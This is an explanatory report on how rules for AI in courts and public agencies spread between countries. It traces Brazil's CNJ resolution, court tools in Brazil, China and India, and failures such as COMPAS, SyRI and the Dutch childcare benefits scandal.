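# How AI in Courts and Public Agencies Spreads Between Countries, and How the Rules Follow

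## What it means for one country's AI rules to shape another's

Courts and public agencies in many countries use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort files, draft documents, estimate risks and, in some places, settle claims. The people who write rules for these uses often work from earlier foreign rules. Brazil is a well-documented case. Its National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça, CNJ) administers and regulates every Brazilian court except the Supreme Court. On 21 August 2020 it issued its first rules on AI, *Resolução Nº 332* (2020). Two adjacent reasons in the preamble are that Brazil had no specific rules on the subject and that a European text on it already existed.

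That text was the *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems*, published in December 2018 by CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice. Brazil does not belong to the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union (EU). The Charter is also soft law, meaning guidance that nobody can enforce in court. It sets out five principles: respect for fundamental rights; non-discrimination; quality and security; transparency, impartiality and fairness; and "under user control", meaning that the person using a tool stays in charge of it. Chapters II to VII of the Brazilian resolution cover nearly the same subjects in nearly the same order: fundamental rights, non-discrimination, transparency, governance and quality, security, and user control.

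Brazilian lawyers have treated the Charter's influence on the resolution as fact. In two 2022 articles hosted by the country's national school for judges, *Sob Controle do Usuário* says the Charter inspired much of the resolution, and *Os desafios do controle ético da inteligência artificial aplicada pelo juiz* calls the Charter its basis. The CNJ also added requirements of its own. Article 10 obliges courts to report their AI projects to the CNJ and deposit their models in Sinapses, a platform the CNJ runs, and it forbids them to build a model that duplicates an existing one. Those duties suited a country whose courts had 64 AI projects, by a 2020 count from the research institution Fundação Getulio Vargas.

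Political scientists call this kind of influence diffusion. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, define it as a situation in which earlier choices in other countries systematically condition a government's own choice, sometimes through international organisations or private bodies. Fabrizio Gilardi's handbook chapter *Transnational diffusion* describes a consensus around this core idea of interdependence. Regulatory diffusion occurs when other countries' earlier choices influence a country's choice of rule. The competing explanation is that each government decided alone, for domestic reasons. Simmons and colleagues treat independent choice as the null hypothesis, the default explanation that anyone claiming diffusion must provide evidence against.

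### Four mechanisms

Simmons and colleagues distinguish four ways in which one government's choice can move another's.

Learning happens when evidence from elsewhere changes a government's beliefs. For example, more countries signed bilateral investment treaties, which protect foreign investors, in years when the treaties were most strongly correlated with inflows of foreign investment. Under competition, a government follows a rival for fear of losing trade or capital, and developing countries were much more likely to sign those same treaties once their main competitors had. Under coercion, a stronger party changes a weaker one's incentives, as the International Monetary Fund does when it attaches policy conditions to a loan. Emulation is copying to resemble others or to meet a norm, as when many developing countries ratified labour treaties guaranteeing welfare rights they could not afford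 to provide.

In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) use everyday examples to distinguish learning from emulation, which they call imitation. Learners look at an action and its results, while imitators look at who took it. For example, a child who stays away from a hot stove after seeing someone get burned on it has learned, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did has imitated.

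A study of antismoking laws in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 tested whether the laws spread through learning, imitation, competition and coercion. It measured learning by how widely other cities in the same state had adopted the law, imitation by whether the nearest larger city had it, competition by the likely loss of business to neighbouring towns, and coercion by whether a state law already covered the city or barred it from going further. The study found evidence of all four mechanisms. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the others, and small cities imitated more and learned less than large ones.

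The learning indicator worked because cities rarely repealed antismoking laws and health researchers had shown that the laws cut smoking. Shipan and Volden concede that without such a track record it is hard to tell what a government learned from its predecessors. AI rules usually lack one. When the CNJ adopted Resolution 332, the European Charter was twenty months old, too new for anyone to know whether courts that followed it did better than others. The CNJ's choice therefore looks more like emulating a respected body than learning from results, although it also solved a practical problem, since projects were multiplying and no rules existed. Nobody appears to have coerced Brazil. Competition is also a poor explanation, because the theory applies to policies that affect trade or investment, and a rule on how judges use software hardly does.

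Real cases seldom fit just one of these mechanisms. Simmons and colleagues admit that the Fund's influence may work through its ideas as well as its loans, and that learning comes close to emulation when officials look only at a few familiar countries. Learning can also go wrong. They introduce a study of cuts to public employment in rich countries, which found that governments acted on evidence that smaller public sectors helped growth and heavily discounted evidence that larger ones did.

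### What crosses the border

Legal texts can spread between countries, as the Charter's principles did, but so can tools and news stories. When an agency buys, licenses or adapts software that a foreign court or company built, it also takes on the designer's choices about what the tool records and who can overrule it. Those choices may become a de facto standard, a practice that others follow although no law requires it. Press coverage of a foreign court's AI may influence lawmakers even if the court never built the system.

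An AI failure in one country can also serve as a warning that shapes the rules in another, even where the software was never used. The Brazilian article *Justiça Preditiva* discusses American software that estimates the probability of reoffending, which critics accuse of discriminating against Black people. It then recommends that Brazilian courts observe, at the least, the principles of the European Charter. The article thus treats an American failure as a reason for Brazil to adopt a European text, although Brazil had not used the American software and, until then, had no rules on the subject.

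### The Brussels Effect

The best-known theory of how rules spread is the "Brussels Effect", a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined for the spread of EU rules abroad. She summarizes it in an interview in *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021). The effect has two forms.

The de facto form works through companies. A firm that wants European customers has to meet EU rules, and often finds it cheaper or better for its reputation to apply them everywhere. Bradford gives five conditions for this. The jurisdiction needs a large consumer market, the institutions to regulate it, and the political will to write strict rules. The rules must target something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, companies must have a technical, legal or economic reason to keep one standard worldwide, such as the cost of running two versions of a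 product. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

In the de jure form, states copy EU rules into their own law. Companies that already comply may lobby for this at home, so the first form can lead to the second. Bradford adds that EU texts are detailed, exist in many languages and suit countries with fewer regulators of their own. Of the four mechanisms, this copying can be learning or emulation, or closer to coercion when the EU makes a trade agreement depend on it. Only the de jure form is regulatory diffusion in the strict sense, because a company's worldwide settings are not a country's choice of rule.

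The de facto form is partial even on the web, where the theory should work well. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) covers 525 popular websites visited from several countries. About 28% showed cookie banners everywhere, a sign of EU privacy rules at work worldwide. Others showed banners mainly to visitors in the EU, or to nobody. The sites made about half as many connections to tracking services for visitors in Germany or Spain as for visitors outside the EU. Companies that can tell where their users are can limit privacy protections to those in Europe.

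Public bodies are even harder to reach this way. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected companies to carry parts of the EU's draft AI Act abroad, including in some legal technology. They thought this less likely for various government applications, because those markets tend to be regional. A tool that a court's staff write for their own court is not part of a global product line. The copying of legal texts therefore matters more for courts and agencies. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, finds that the Act, now law, has influenced other countries in a way that fits a pattern of mutual trial and revision better than Bradford's theory.

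Another objection, made by Mei and Broyde (2025) in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, is that Bradford reads compliance as agreement. They argue that Meta, which earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe and has paid more than €2.5 billion in fines for breaking EU privacy law, changed its systems because disobedience was expensive. Bradford herself says that market forces alone are enough to produce the de facto form, so the two sides agree on much of the mechanism. They differ over whether wide compliance lends the rules any legitimacy. The objection has force on this point, because a company may show European consent banners to foreign users to keep its own costs down, which is no evidence that their governments agree with the rules.

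### What the AI does

Courts use AI for very different jobs, and a rule that makes sense for one may be pointless or too weak for another. Four functions are enough to distinguish these jobs.

| Function | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical work | Sorts, labels and routes material | Classifying petitions and case files |
| Research and drafting | Finds material or proposes text for a person to edit | Suggesting the draft of a ruling |
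| Prediction | Estimates how likely a future event is | The chance that a higher court will reverse a decision, or that a defendant will reoffend |
| Deciding | Fixes the outcome unless someone steps in | Allocating welfare benefits automatically |

The 64 Brazilian projects included examples of the first three. The CNJ wrote its rules with the difference in mind. General duties such as data security and tests for bias apply to every model. Where a system proposes a decision, Article 17 requires that the user can review the proposal and the data behind it, and that the proposal is never binding. Under Article 18, court users must be told that an AI proposal is not binding and that the competent authority always examines it. Where a system helps to write a judicial decision, the main criterion for choosing the technique under Article 19 is whether the steps that led to the result can be explained,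 and the judge must be able to supervise the system. Together, these articles require human oversight, meaning that a person can check, reject and answer for what an AI system produces.

The boundaries between these functions are harder to draw in practice than on paper. If a judge signs a draft ruling unread, or officials always follow a risk score, the AI tool has in effect made the decision. The distinctions also matter for how rules spread, because a country may borrow a rule written for one function and apply it to another. Two countries may both require "human control" when one means that a clerk can correct a misfiled petition and the other means that a judge must reason independently of a score.

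### Evidence of borrowing

Four kinds of evidence can show that one country borrowed from another: an express citation, copied wording, drafters who worked on both texts, or a contract to transfer a tool. Resolution 332 has both a citation and closely matching headings, which is unusually good evidence.

*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the guidance on AI in schools issued by 35 states and Puerto Rico. The documents covered similar topics, with 97% addressing data privacy and 97% addressing academic integrity. Yet only 61 of their 5,351 references were to another jurisdiction, and the later document took and acknowledged something specific in only eight of those cases. The other 53 were footnotes or entries in lists of resources.

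Much of the similarity instead came from shared sources. Many of the documents are based on the same federal privacy laws, and 28 of the 36 cite TeachAI, a non-profit initiative that publishes model guidance. Wyoming reproduced TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. The researchers found the full extent of the overlap by comparing the texts, because counting citations would have missed some of it. Two states can therefore share a paragraph even if neither has read the other's document.

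Publishing early helped but did not guarantee influence. Oregon, North Carolina and Washington published early and are among the states that others cite most. California published a month after Oregon, and only four states cite it. Borrowing between countries may well look different, since U.S. states share a language and federal law. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that an early adopter (a country whose courts or agencies put AI into regular use before most others did) becomes a model.

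Each kind of evidence has a weakness. A citation may be a courtesy, and shared wording may come from a common third source. Shared experts may reflect a government's wishes as much as shape them. Simmons and colleagues note that Latin American governments may have sent economists to study in Chicago because they already wanted free-market policies. A contract proves that the tool moved but is weak evidence about the rules around it. The test also misses influence that leaves no trace, such as a conversation between judges at a conference, so it will undercount borrowing. Undercounting is the better error because it is so easy to see borrowing where there was none.

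Generative AI, which writes text or makes other content, shows how two countries can adopt similar rules without one influencing the other. ChatGPT became available in late 2022, and lawyers in many countries were soon using the same product, which tended to produce citations to court decisions that do not exist. Judges in two countries who then told lawyers to check every citation may never have heard of each other, since the remedy is fairly obvious. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) makes the same point about governments' public lists of their AI systems. Similar design cannot by itself establish borrowing, because administrations with similar problems and a limited stock of categories may arrive at similar forms. Dates are useful only for ruling out copying, since no country can have copied a rule that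 did not yet exist.

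## Before 2022: why Brazil and China built court tools first

Before ChatGPT, a court that wanted AI usually had to build or commission it and train it on legal documents from its own country. Few courts had enough of these documents in digital form. Brazil's and China's did, although they have little else in common. Brazilian judges have tenure and the judiciary runs its own finances, while Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party. By early 2019, both countries were using AI tools on live cases.

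### Brazil's backlog and its digital files

Brazil's 1988 Constitution opens the courts to everyone and promises free legal help to people who cannot afford it. Partly as a result, Brazilians go to court more than almost anyone else. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) puts the number of pending cases in 2023 at about 83.8 million. Only about 12% of disputes settle, and the average judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or 8.6 final rulings every working day. Isabela Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who helped draft the CNJ's later rules on generative AI.

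A backlog gives courts a reason to want software, but the software also needs digital text. Brazil began to produce that text after 2006, when Law 11.419 authorised electronic case files. Courts adopted different systems at different speeds, but by 2021 litigants were filing 97.2% of new cases electronically.

Ferrari and colleagues also credit the CNJ's central authority over the courts and their technology. Depieri and Meier, in *Artificial Intelligence In Brazilian Courts*, describe a much looser arrangement, in which each court decides whether to build a tool, buy one or use one the CNJ offers. The timing supports their account of how development began. The Supreme Court, the only court the CNJ does not govern, launched the country's first judicial AI tool two years before the CNJ had any AI rules. Central authority mattered more later, when other courts followed and somebody had to connect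 their data and track their models.

### VICTOR: matching appeals to known themes

Brazil's Supreme Court had trouble sorting its cases, most of which are appeals claiming that a lower court violated the Constitution. Such an appeal must have "general repercussion", meaning that the issue matters beyond the parties. Once the court has ruled on such an issue, called a theme, lower courts apply the ruling to every case that raises it. Staff therefore have to check each new appeal against the list of existing themes, and the court can send a matching appeal back to the lower court.

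The court built VICTOR with the University of Brasília, starting research in 2017 and putting the tool into operation in August 2018. Luz de Araujo, de Campos and colleagues (2020), who were members of the university team, reported in their paper *VICTOR* that the court received about 42,000 cases every six months and that staff took 22,000 hours to sort them.

VICTOR first checks whether a file contains usable text or scanned images, and runs character recognition on the images. It then splits the file into separate documents, because some cases arrive as one long volume with no index. Next it labels the documents that matter for the decision, such as the appeal petition, the ruling under appeal and the original judgment, and puts the rest under "others". Finally it compares the case with the 28 most common themes and suggests any that fit. *Courting AI* (Belli, Nunes and colleagues, 2026)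 gives the number of themes at launch as 27. When VICTOR is uncertain, it returns "inconclusive". A civil servant always makes the final decision.

People had to label the training examples first. Four lawyers labelled 6,814 documents for an early version, according to *Document classification using a Bi-LSTM to unclog Brazil's supreme court* (2018). Court experts later labelled the documents in almost 45,000 appeals.

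The university team's tests show that a single accuracy figure can be misleading. In the main test set for labelling documents, about nine in ten pages belonged to the category "others", so a program that gave every page that label would have scored 87 out of 100 on a measure that weights each category by its size. The team's neural network scored almost 95 on that measure, but only about 71 when all six categories counted equally, and about 75 once the team also used the order of the pages. The strongest method for matching themes scored about 98 on one theme but only about 69 on another. The software did better when it saw every page than when it saw only the documents that lawyers consider relevant, although the court's experts had expected the opposite.

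The best-known claims about VICTOR's effects come from the court itself. It reported that the tool could find and label five documents in a case file in about four seconds with 94% accuracy, work that takes an employee 44 minutes. Belli and colleagues repeat a reported saving of 22,000 hours every six months. This figure is best read as a forecast, because it comes from the court's announcement that the tool was starting work. It is also generous, because it equals the time that Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave for all the manual sorting, and staff still check every suggestion. Depieri and Meier found no public figures on how many appeals VICTOR has helped to decide, and no sign that the court had updated the training data, which dated from 2014 to 2017. Lawyers are not told whether VICTOR assessed their case.

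A civil servant checks the tool's suggestions, which is a fairly practical form of human oversight. Belli and colleagues point out that the tool replaces a hard question (which of the court's themes, if any, does this appeal raise?) with an easier one (does it raise this theme?). A clerk can answer the easier question quickly and competently, but a clerk who only confirms or rejects suggestions is less likely to notice a theme that the tool failed to suggest.

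Foreign courts could not easily have adopted VICTOR as a finished product, because its categories are rulings of one court, in Portuguese, under one constitution. They could copy the method or the idea, but would have to label their own cases and train their own models.

### Athos: grouping appeals that raise the same question

The Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for matters outside the Constitution, faced a similar flood and created a different kind of tool in 2019. When many appeals raise the same legal question, the court can select a few, decide them and fix a "thesis" that lower courts apply to the rest. Staff must compare each new appeal with the existing list of such questions. According to *GLARE* (2024), an appeal may become a candidate for this treatment, wait until the court settles a question already under review, or return to the court below, which applies an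 existing thesis. The comparison is difficult because the list keeps growing and two entries may concern the same article of the same law.

VICTOR can recognise only themes that it was trained on. Athos groups appeals that seem to raise the same question, based on how similar their texts are, so it can find a recurring dispute that is not yet on the list. It does this before the court assigns the appeals to judges. It also flags groups with diverging rulings and cases that may overturn a precedent. Staff and judges then decide whether a group deserves a single binding ruling.

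Ferrari and colleagues report that Athos played a part in 40% of the new recurring disputes that the court formally recognised in 2020 and 2021, and that internal requests to use it grew by 211%, which shows that staff wanted the tool. As evidence of its effect on caseloads, they cite a 2022 study by Guilherme Silva Figueiredo at the University of Brasília. By mid-2021, more than 350,000 cases had ended in the lower courts without reaching the Superior Court. The federal government's lawyers filed 11.2% fewer appeals there than in the same period a year earlier, and withdrew more than 1,400.

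It is hard to say how much of this was due to Athos. The figures compare two periods rather than courts with and without the tool, and the pandemic disrupted litigation in both years. A binding ruling also discourages appeals whether software or a clerk spotted the question. The national backlog has hardly changed. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give about 80 million pending cases for 2017, and Depieri and Meier about 79 million for the middle of 2025. New cases kept arriving throughout, so the totals don't show that the tools failed, but they don't support the larger hopes for them either.

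### CODEX and Sinapses: shared data and shared models

Tools like these suited individual courts with their own data. Elsewhere in Brazil, courts ran many incompatible case systems, and even the first and second levels of the same court could have trouble exchanging files. To address this, the CNJ developed CODEX with the state court of Rondônia. CODEX extracts the text of decisions and filings from each court's system, along with details such as dates and procedural steps, and stores everything in a standard form in one national repository. The CNJ made it compulsory in March 2022. By March 2026 it held more than 386 million lawsuits, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Brazil* (2026).

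Sinapses, which also originated in Rondônia, holds the models. A court can use it to train a model on labelled examples, store successive versions, share the model with other courts and open it to audit. The CNJ's 2020 rules made it compulsory to deposit models there, so the platform also serves as a register. With CODEX supplying data and Sinapses supplying models, a small court could in principle adopt a larger court's tool instead of building one from scratch.

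Many courts still started their own AI projects. A 2019 CNJ handbook documented 14 AI initiatives, and by 2023 courts were reporting 140, of which 77 were still in planning or early development. Depieri and Meier cite research showing that by the end of 2023 courts had abandoned more than 65% of all recorded projects. Ranking countries by the number of court AI projects therefore overstates how much AI their courts use, and foreign accounts often mention Brazil's total first.

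### China's smart courts and similar-case search

China's courts also had too few judges for their caseload. Since 1978 the number of cases has grown about thirtyfold and the number of judges only about threefold, according to research that Ferrari and colleagues cite. From 2014 the state deliberately cut the number of judges to professionalise the courts, requiring them to pass a new selection process. This worsened the shortage. By the Supreme People's Court's count, the number of judges fell from about 212,000 to about 120,000 by 2017.

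The digital text came from another reform in 2014, when China's Supreme People's Court, the country's highest, ordered courts to publish their judgments on China Judgments Online. The site now holds more than 160 million documents. In 2016 the court launched the "smart court" programme, which covers online filing and hearings, automated paperwork and AI assistance for judges and the public. HKU Bulletin's *The Appeal of Machine Justice* (2021) describes courthouse machines that estimate people's chances of winning before they sue.

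China had other motives besides workload. Papagianneas, in *Towards Smarter and Fairer Justice?*, reviews the Chinese scholarship on the programme and finds four aims: efficiency, consistency, fairness, and transparency combined with supervision. The last matters a great deal, because the same software that helps judges also makes it easier for their superiors to watch them. The state also wanted to lead the world in AI, and advanced courts were a good way to promote that ambition.

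China's main tools are similar-case systems, which its courts began to introduce in 2015. The steps are roughly the same across provinces. The judge uploads the complaint or the record of a hearing, and the software searches millions of past judgments for comparable cases. A second program analyses how those cases ended and can suggest an outcome, list the usual remedies and, in criminal cases, calculate the expected sentence. A third can draft the judgment. Accountability rules then push the judge to decide in line with the earlier cases, although China, like Brazil, has a legal tradition based on codes rather than precedent.

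In some settings, a judge who disagrees with an AI ruling must explain why in writing. Ferrari and colleagues describe automatic alerts only for FaXin, a language model that the Supreme People's Court introduced in 2024. When a judge's decision differs from FaXin's recommendation, the system notifies supervisors, and the record feeds into the judge's performance review. The similar-case systems of the 2010s were already meant to narrow judges' discretion.

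Any such comparison depends on what the database contains, and courts did not publish every judgment. Ferrari and colleagues make this point, citing *Automating Fairness?* by Stern, Liebman and colleagues among other work. If courts hold back certain kinds of cases, the "typical" sentence is typical only of the published ones, and a judge under pressure to match it will base new decisions on an incomplete record.

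Shanghai built the best-known system for criminal cases. From 2017 the city's courts, prosecutors and police worked with the speech-recognition company iFlytek on System 206, which helps check evidence, displays documents on spoken command, transcribes hearings and identifies speakers. A Shanghai court first used it at a trial in January 2019. Later studies found that its benefits were uneven and that officials used it mostly in simple, high-volume cases.

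Independent measurements of time saved are scarce. *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?* (Chen and Li, 2020) draws on a survey of roughly 1,000 internet users and interviews with more than 100 people seeking legal aid. According to a summary of that work in Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China* (2021), technology was helping courts with backlogs and giving litigants cheaper options. Such a survey is good evidence of how people see the courts, but weaker evidence of how much faster cases move. Publicity about a Hangzhou assistant that resolved one case in under 30 minutes is weaker still, since a court can choose which case to show.

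The Chinese and Brazilian tools have much in common technically, since both compare a case with earlier ones. The main difference is that VICTOR and Athos help staff sort appeals before a judge has ruled, while the Chinese systems also compare the judge's ruling with other judges' rulings. Stern and colleagues warn that other countries may face the same politics when they bring AI into their courts, and that enthusiasm for government by algorithm could combine with attacks on judicial authority. A country that copied the software for efficiency could thus acquire a means of supervising judges without planning to.

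*Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) compares AI in Chinese courts with AI in American, British and Australian courts and concludes that shared terms such as "transparency" and "fairness" conceal fundamentally different interpretations.

### India: the backlog without the files

A backlog of about 40 million cases in its lower courts was not enough to make India one of the first countries to build these tools. Much of the court record was still on paper. The national eCourts programme put case tracking, online filing and other services on the internet, but as late as 2023 the government approved a new phase with a large budget for scanning court records. A system like VICTOR, which has to read the whole file of each appeal, would have had few digital files to read in most Indian courts.

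The Supreme Court of India chose a task that did not need those files. In November 2019 it introduced SUVAS (Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software; "vidhik anuvaad" means "legal translation"), which translates judicial documents between English and Indian languages. The court works in English, which most Indians do not read, so litigants may be unable to understand the judgments in their own cases. Translation software needs only the document and examples of good translations. SUVAS does not sort cases or suggest results, but a mistranslated term may change what a ruling appears to require.

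India adopted AI at about the same time as Brazil and China but used it for a different purpose. The difference fits the idea that what a court can build depends on its digital files, though three countries are too few to separate that cause from others, such as the CNJ's power or the Chinese state's ambitions.

### What predicts adoption in 28 democracies

Guitton, Druta and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of artificial intelligence in the judiciary*, studied a larger group of 28 advanced democracies to find what predicts whether a country announces that it will adopt AI in its courts. They concluded that the promise of efficiency was not enough to explain the pattern, since every government can hope for that. Countries were more likely to make an announcement if they had longer waits for trial, a left-leaning government, and neighbours whose governments used more technology.

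The finding on waiting times is consistent with the histories of Brazil and China. Politics explains Brazil's case less well, because the Supreme Court started VICTOR itself without needing a government proposal. The sample includes only democracies, so it leaves out China.

The finding about neighbours is the most interesting one for regulatory diffusion, but it concerns their general use of digital government, not their use of AI in courts. A government may have followed its neighbours. But neighbouring countries also tend to have similar incomes, and some belong to the same international programmes, so they might adopt digital government together without copying one another. The finding therefore doesn't rule out Simmons and colleagues' null hypothesis that each government decided alone.

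With only 28 countries, a few different cases could change the result, and it is difficult to hold other influences constant. The outcome is also based on what countries say publicly about adopting AI. An earlier version of the paper, *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in the Judiciary*, examined what drives a country's willingness to "present itself as adopting AI". A government can announce a tool that judges never use, and a court can use one for years without publicity. Officials in other countries are still most likely to hear about the announced tool, whether or not it is used.

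## 2016 to 2023: failures in sentencing and welfare software, and the laws they changed

Brazil's and China's first court tools mostly sorted files and compared cases. Over the same years, courts and agencies in the United States, the Netherlands and Australia used software to score defendants, pick out suspected fraudsters and calculate debts. Some of this software did serious damage, and people in other countries took the results as a warning about AI.

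Not all of this software was AI under the EU's AI Act, which excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt, the Australian debt-recovery scheme, was not AI because it ran on a fixed averaging rule. SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system, probably wasn't either, if the Dutch government described it accurately. The Dutch tax authority's risk model for childcare benefits was AI because it learned from past cases. COMPAS, American software that estimates the risk of reoffending, is harder to classify because its maker keeps the formula secret. The legal scholar van Dijck uses it as an example of machine learning, in contrast to a simpler statistical tool for released prisoners.

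### COMPAS: a secret score with a warning attached

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report that included a COMPAS assessment.

COMPAS combines a defendant's criminal record with interview answers and compares them with data on other offenders. It scores the risks of pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. A score describes how people with a similar history tend to behave, not the chance that this particular person will reoffend. The company Northpointe designed the tool to help corrections officials place offenders and plan their treatment.

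Loomis scored high on all three scales. The background report cautioned that the scores were not meant to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether anyone went to prison. The judge nevertheless cited the risk assessment among his reasons for refusing probation. He gave Loomis consecutive terms of four and seven years, including six years in confinement.

Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of a formula he was not allowed to see. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin replied that he could at least check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report and dispute the resulting scores. The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge had independent reasons for it and said he would have imposed it without COMPAS. It is therefore hard to show that the software harmed Loomis.

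The evidence on accuracy was mixed. A New York study found the tool satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prisons found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, while a 2010 study found that its general scale met the conventional standard but its violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not finished its own study. The court also cited an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which found that COMPAS was far more likely to overrate the risk of Black defendants than of white ones. Northpointe disputed this finding.

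The court limited how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely outside prison. Any background report that contains a COMPAS score must also warn that the formula is secret, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it overrates the risk posed by minority offenders, and that its accuracy needs constant monitoring. These conditions are binding but weak, because a judge who learns that a score may be biased still doesn't know by how much or in which cases. The company that sells COMPAS, equivant, presented the ruling as a victory in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, under the headline "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing".

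Outside the United States, COMPAS is known mainly for ProPublica's finding of racial bias. An appendix to the European Ethical Charter of 2018 discusses the software and that finding. A 2020 resolution by Brazil's National Council of Justice, which cites the Charter, discourages AI in criminal cases, especially models that predict decisions. The Charter's discussion of COMPAS may have prompted this caution, but that is an inference, because the council could have had its own reasons.

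Later rules also look like responses to COMPAS. Ferrari and colleagues report that Brazil's 2025 court rules prohibit using AI to predict reoffending from personality traits. They trace American judges' caution about AI partly to early experience with risk tools, but compare the Brazilian rules to the EU's AI Act. Sahdev (2026) reports in *Supreme Court AI rules* that a preliminary draft from India's Supreme Court would keep AI out of bail and sentencing decisions and prohibit "black-box" risk scores. The American case may have influenced either set of rules, but similar content alone doesn't establish that.

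### SyRI: a fraud score that nobody could check

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") allowed Dutch public bodies to combine their records to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. Two or more bodies, such as a city and the tax administration, could ask the minister of social affairs to run a project. The law let them use 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts, education and health insurance.

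A processing agency replaced names with codes and ran the records through a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, such as a bank balance that had grown very quickly while its owner received benefits, with more points for rarer signs. Anyone whose total reached a fixed cut-off became a potential hit. The agency then restored the names, and analysts at the labour inspectorate decided whom to report as worth investigating. A report could stay on file for two years, and no law required anyone to tell the person about it.

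Civil society groups and a trade union federation sued. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate purpose and that the government should use new technology to do it. But the court held that the law violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life, and declared that the legislation had no binding effect.

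Secrecy was central to the ruling. The government refused to disclose the model or its warning signs, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the court that SyRI was a "simple decision tree" and did not learn from data, but the judges could not verify this. They also could not tell whether a low income or an immigrant background counted as a warning sign, which was a serious concern because the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The analysts' review did not solve the problem, since nobody outside knew how they made their selection.

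The judges objected that nobody had to tell people about a SyRI report unless they asked, and that it was hard to see how people could defend themselves against one. They did not find that SyRI had falsely accused anyone. These objections partly explain why the Wisconsin court allowed a secret formula and the court in The Hague did not. Loomis knew his scores and could correct the answers behind them, whereas a resident of a Dutch problem district might not know that SyRI had processed their data.

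The ruling drew on a foreign case. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, about the British police keeping fingerprints and DNA, the European Court of Human Rights had held that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technology bears "special responsibility" for striking the right balance. The Hague judges applied this principle even though, as they noted, the Dutch legislature claimed no such role. Under this reasoning, an early adopter has to justify its safeguards and cannot excuse weak ones by pointing out that no other country has better.

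The ruling quickly drew attention abroad, helped by Philip Alston, the United Nations' special rapporteur on extreme poverty, who had filed a brief against SyRI. On the day of the judgment he called it "a strong legal precedent for other courts to follow". Scoop, in New Zealand, carried his statement in *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020). The American Society of International Law (ASIL) summarised the case while the judgment was available only in Dutch. The court published an English version a month later.

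These reactions show that people noticed the ruling, but not that it changed a law. The firmest evidence of use abroad is *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) by the British law-reform organisation JUSTICE, which uses SyRI and a second Dutch system as warnings about automated fraud detection. Some of the coverage was also misleading. The Next Web's *Court orders moratorium on black box AI that detects welfare fraud* (2020) put AI in its headline, although the court had accepted, for the purposes of the case, that SyRI did not use deep learning. "Black box" fairly described the secrecy, but readers could easily have mistaken a points system for a machine-learning system.

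### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare allowance. It used a risk model to choose which applications officials should examine, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then enforced the rules so strictly that parents who had made small mistakes on their forms had to pay back thousands of euros. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld such decisions.

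In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, at least 10,000 people were labelled fraudsters, and some lost their jobs, marriages or homes, according to DutchNews.nl (2021). Later that year, *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (DutchNews.nl, 2021) put the number of wrongly accused parents in the tens of thousands. The tax service had singled out some 11,000 families with dual nationality.

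The software was only partly to blame. It influenced who came under suspicion, but people wrote the repayment rules that bankrupted families, officials applied them, and judges approved the results. A more accurate model would have led to fewer investigations of innocent families, but a family with one missing receipt would still have faced an enormous bill.

The government resigned in January 2021, and the state promised each affected family at least €30,000. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of data on dual nationality. The House of Representatives also told ministries and agencies to check whether they used birthplace, nationality or ethnicity as an indicator, according to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO must re-examine the processing of personal data*. A later parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en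 recht* ("blind to people and the law"), examined how the scandal could happen.

The scandal brought down a government, but the Netherlands still has no general law on automated administrative decisions. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, found that no Dutch act defines such a decision, although many policy documents do.

In June 2022, members of the European Parliament from several political groups submitted a formal question to the European Commission, *The Dutch childcare benefit scandal, institutional racism and algorithms* (Rafaela, Semedo and colleagues, 2022). In a debate that October, the Commission replied that it was monitoring the affair closely and had raised it in its 2021 and 2022 rule of law reports (European Parliament, 2022).

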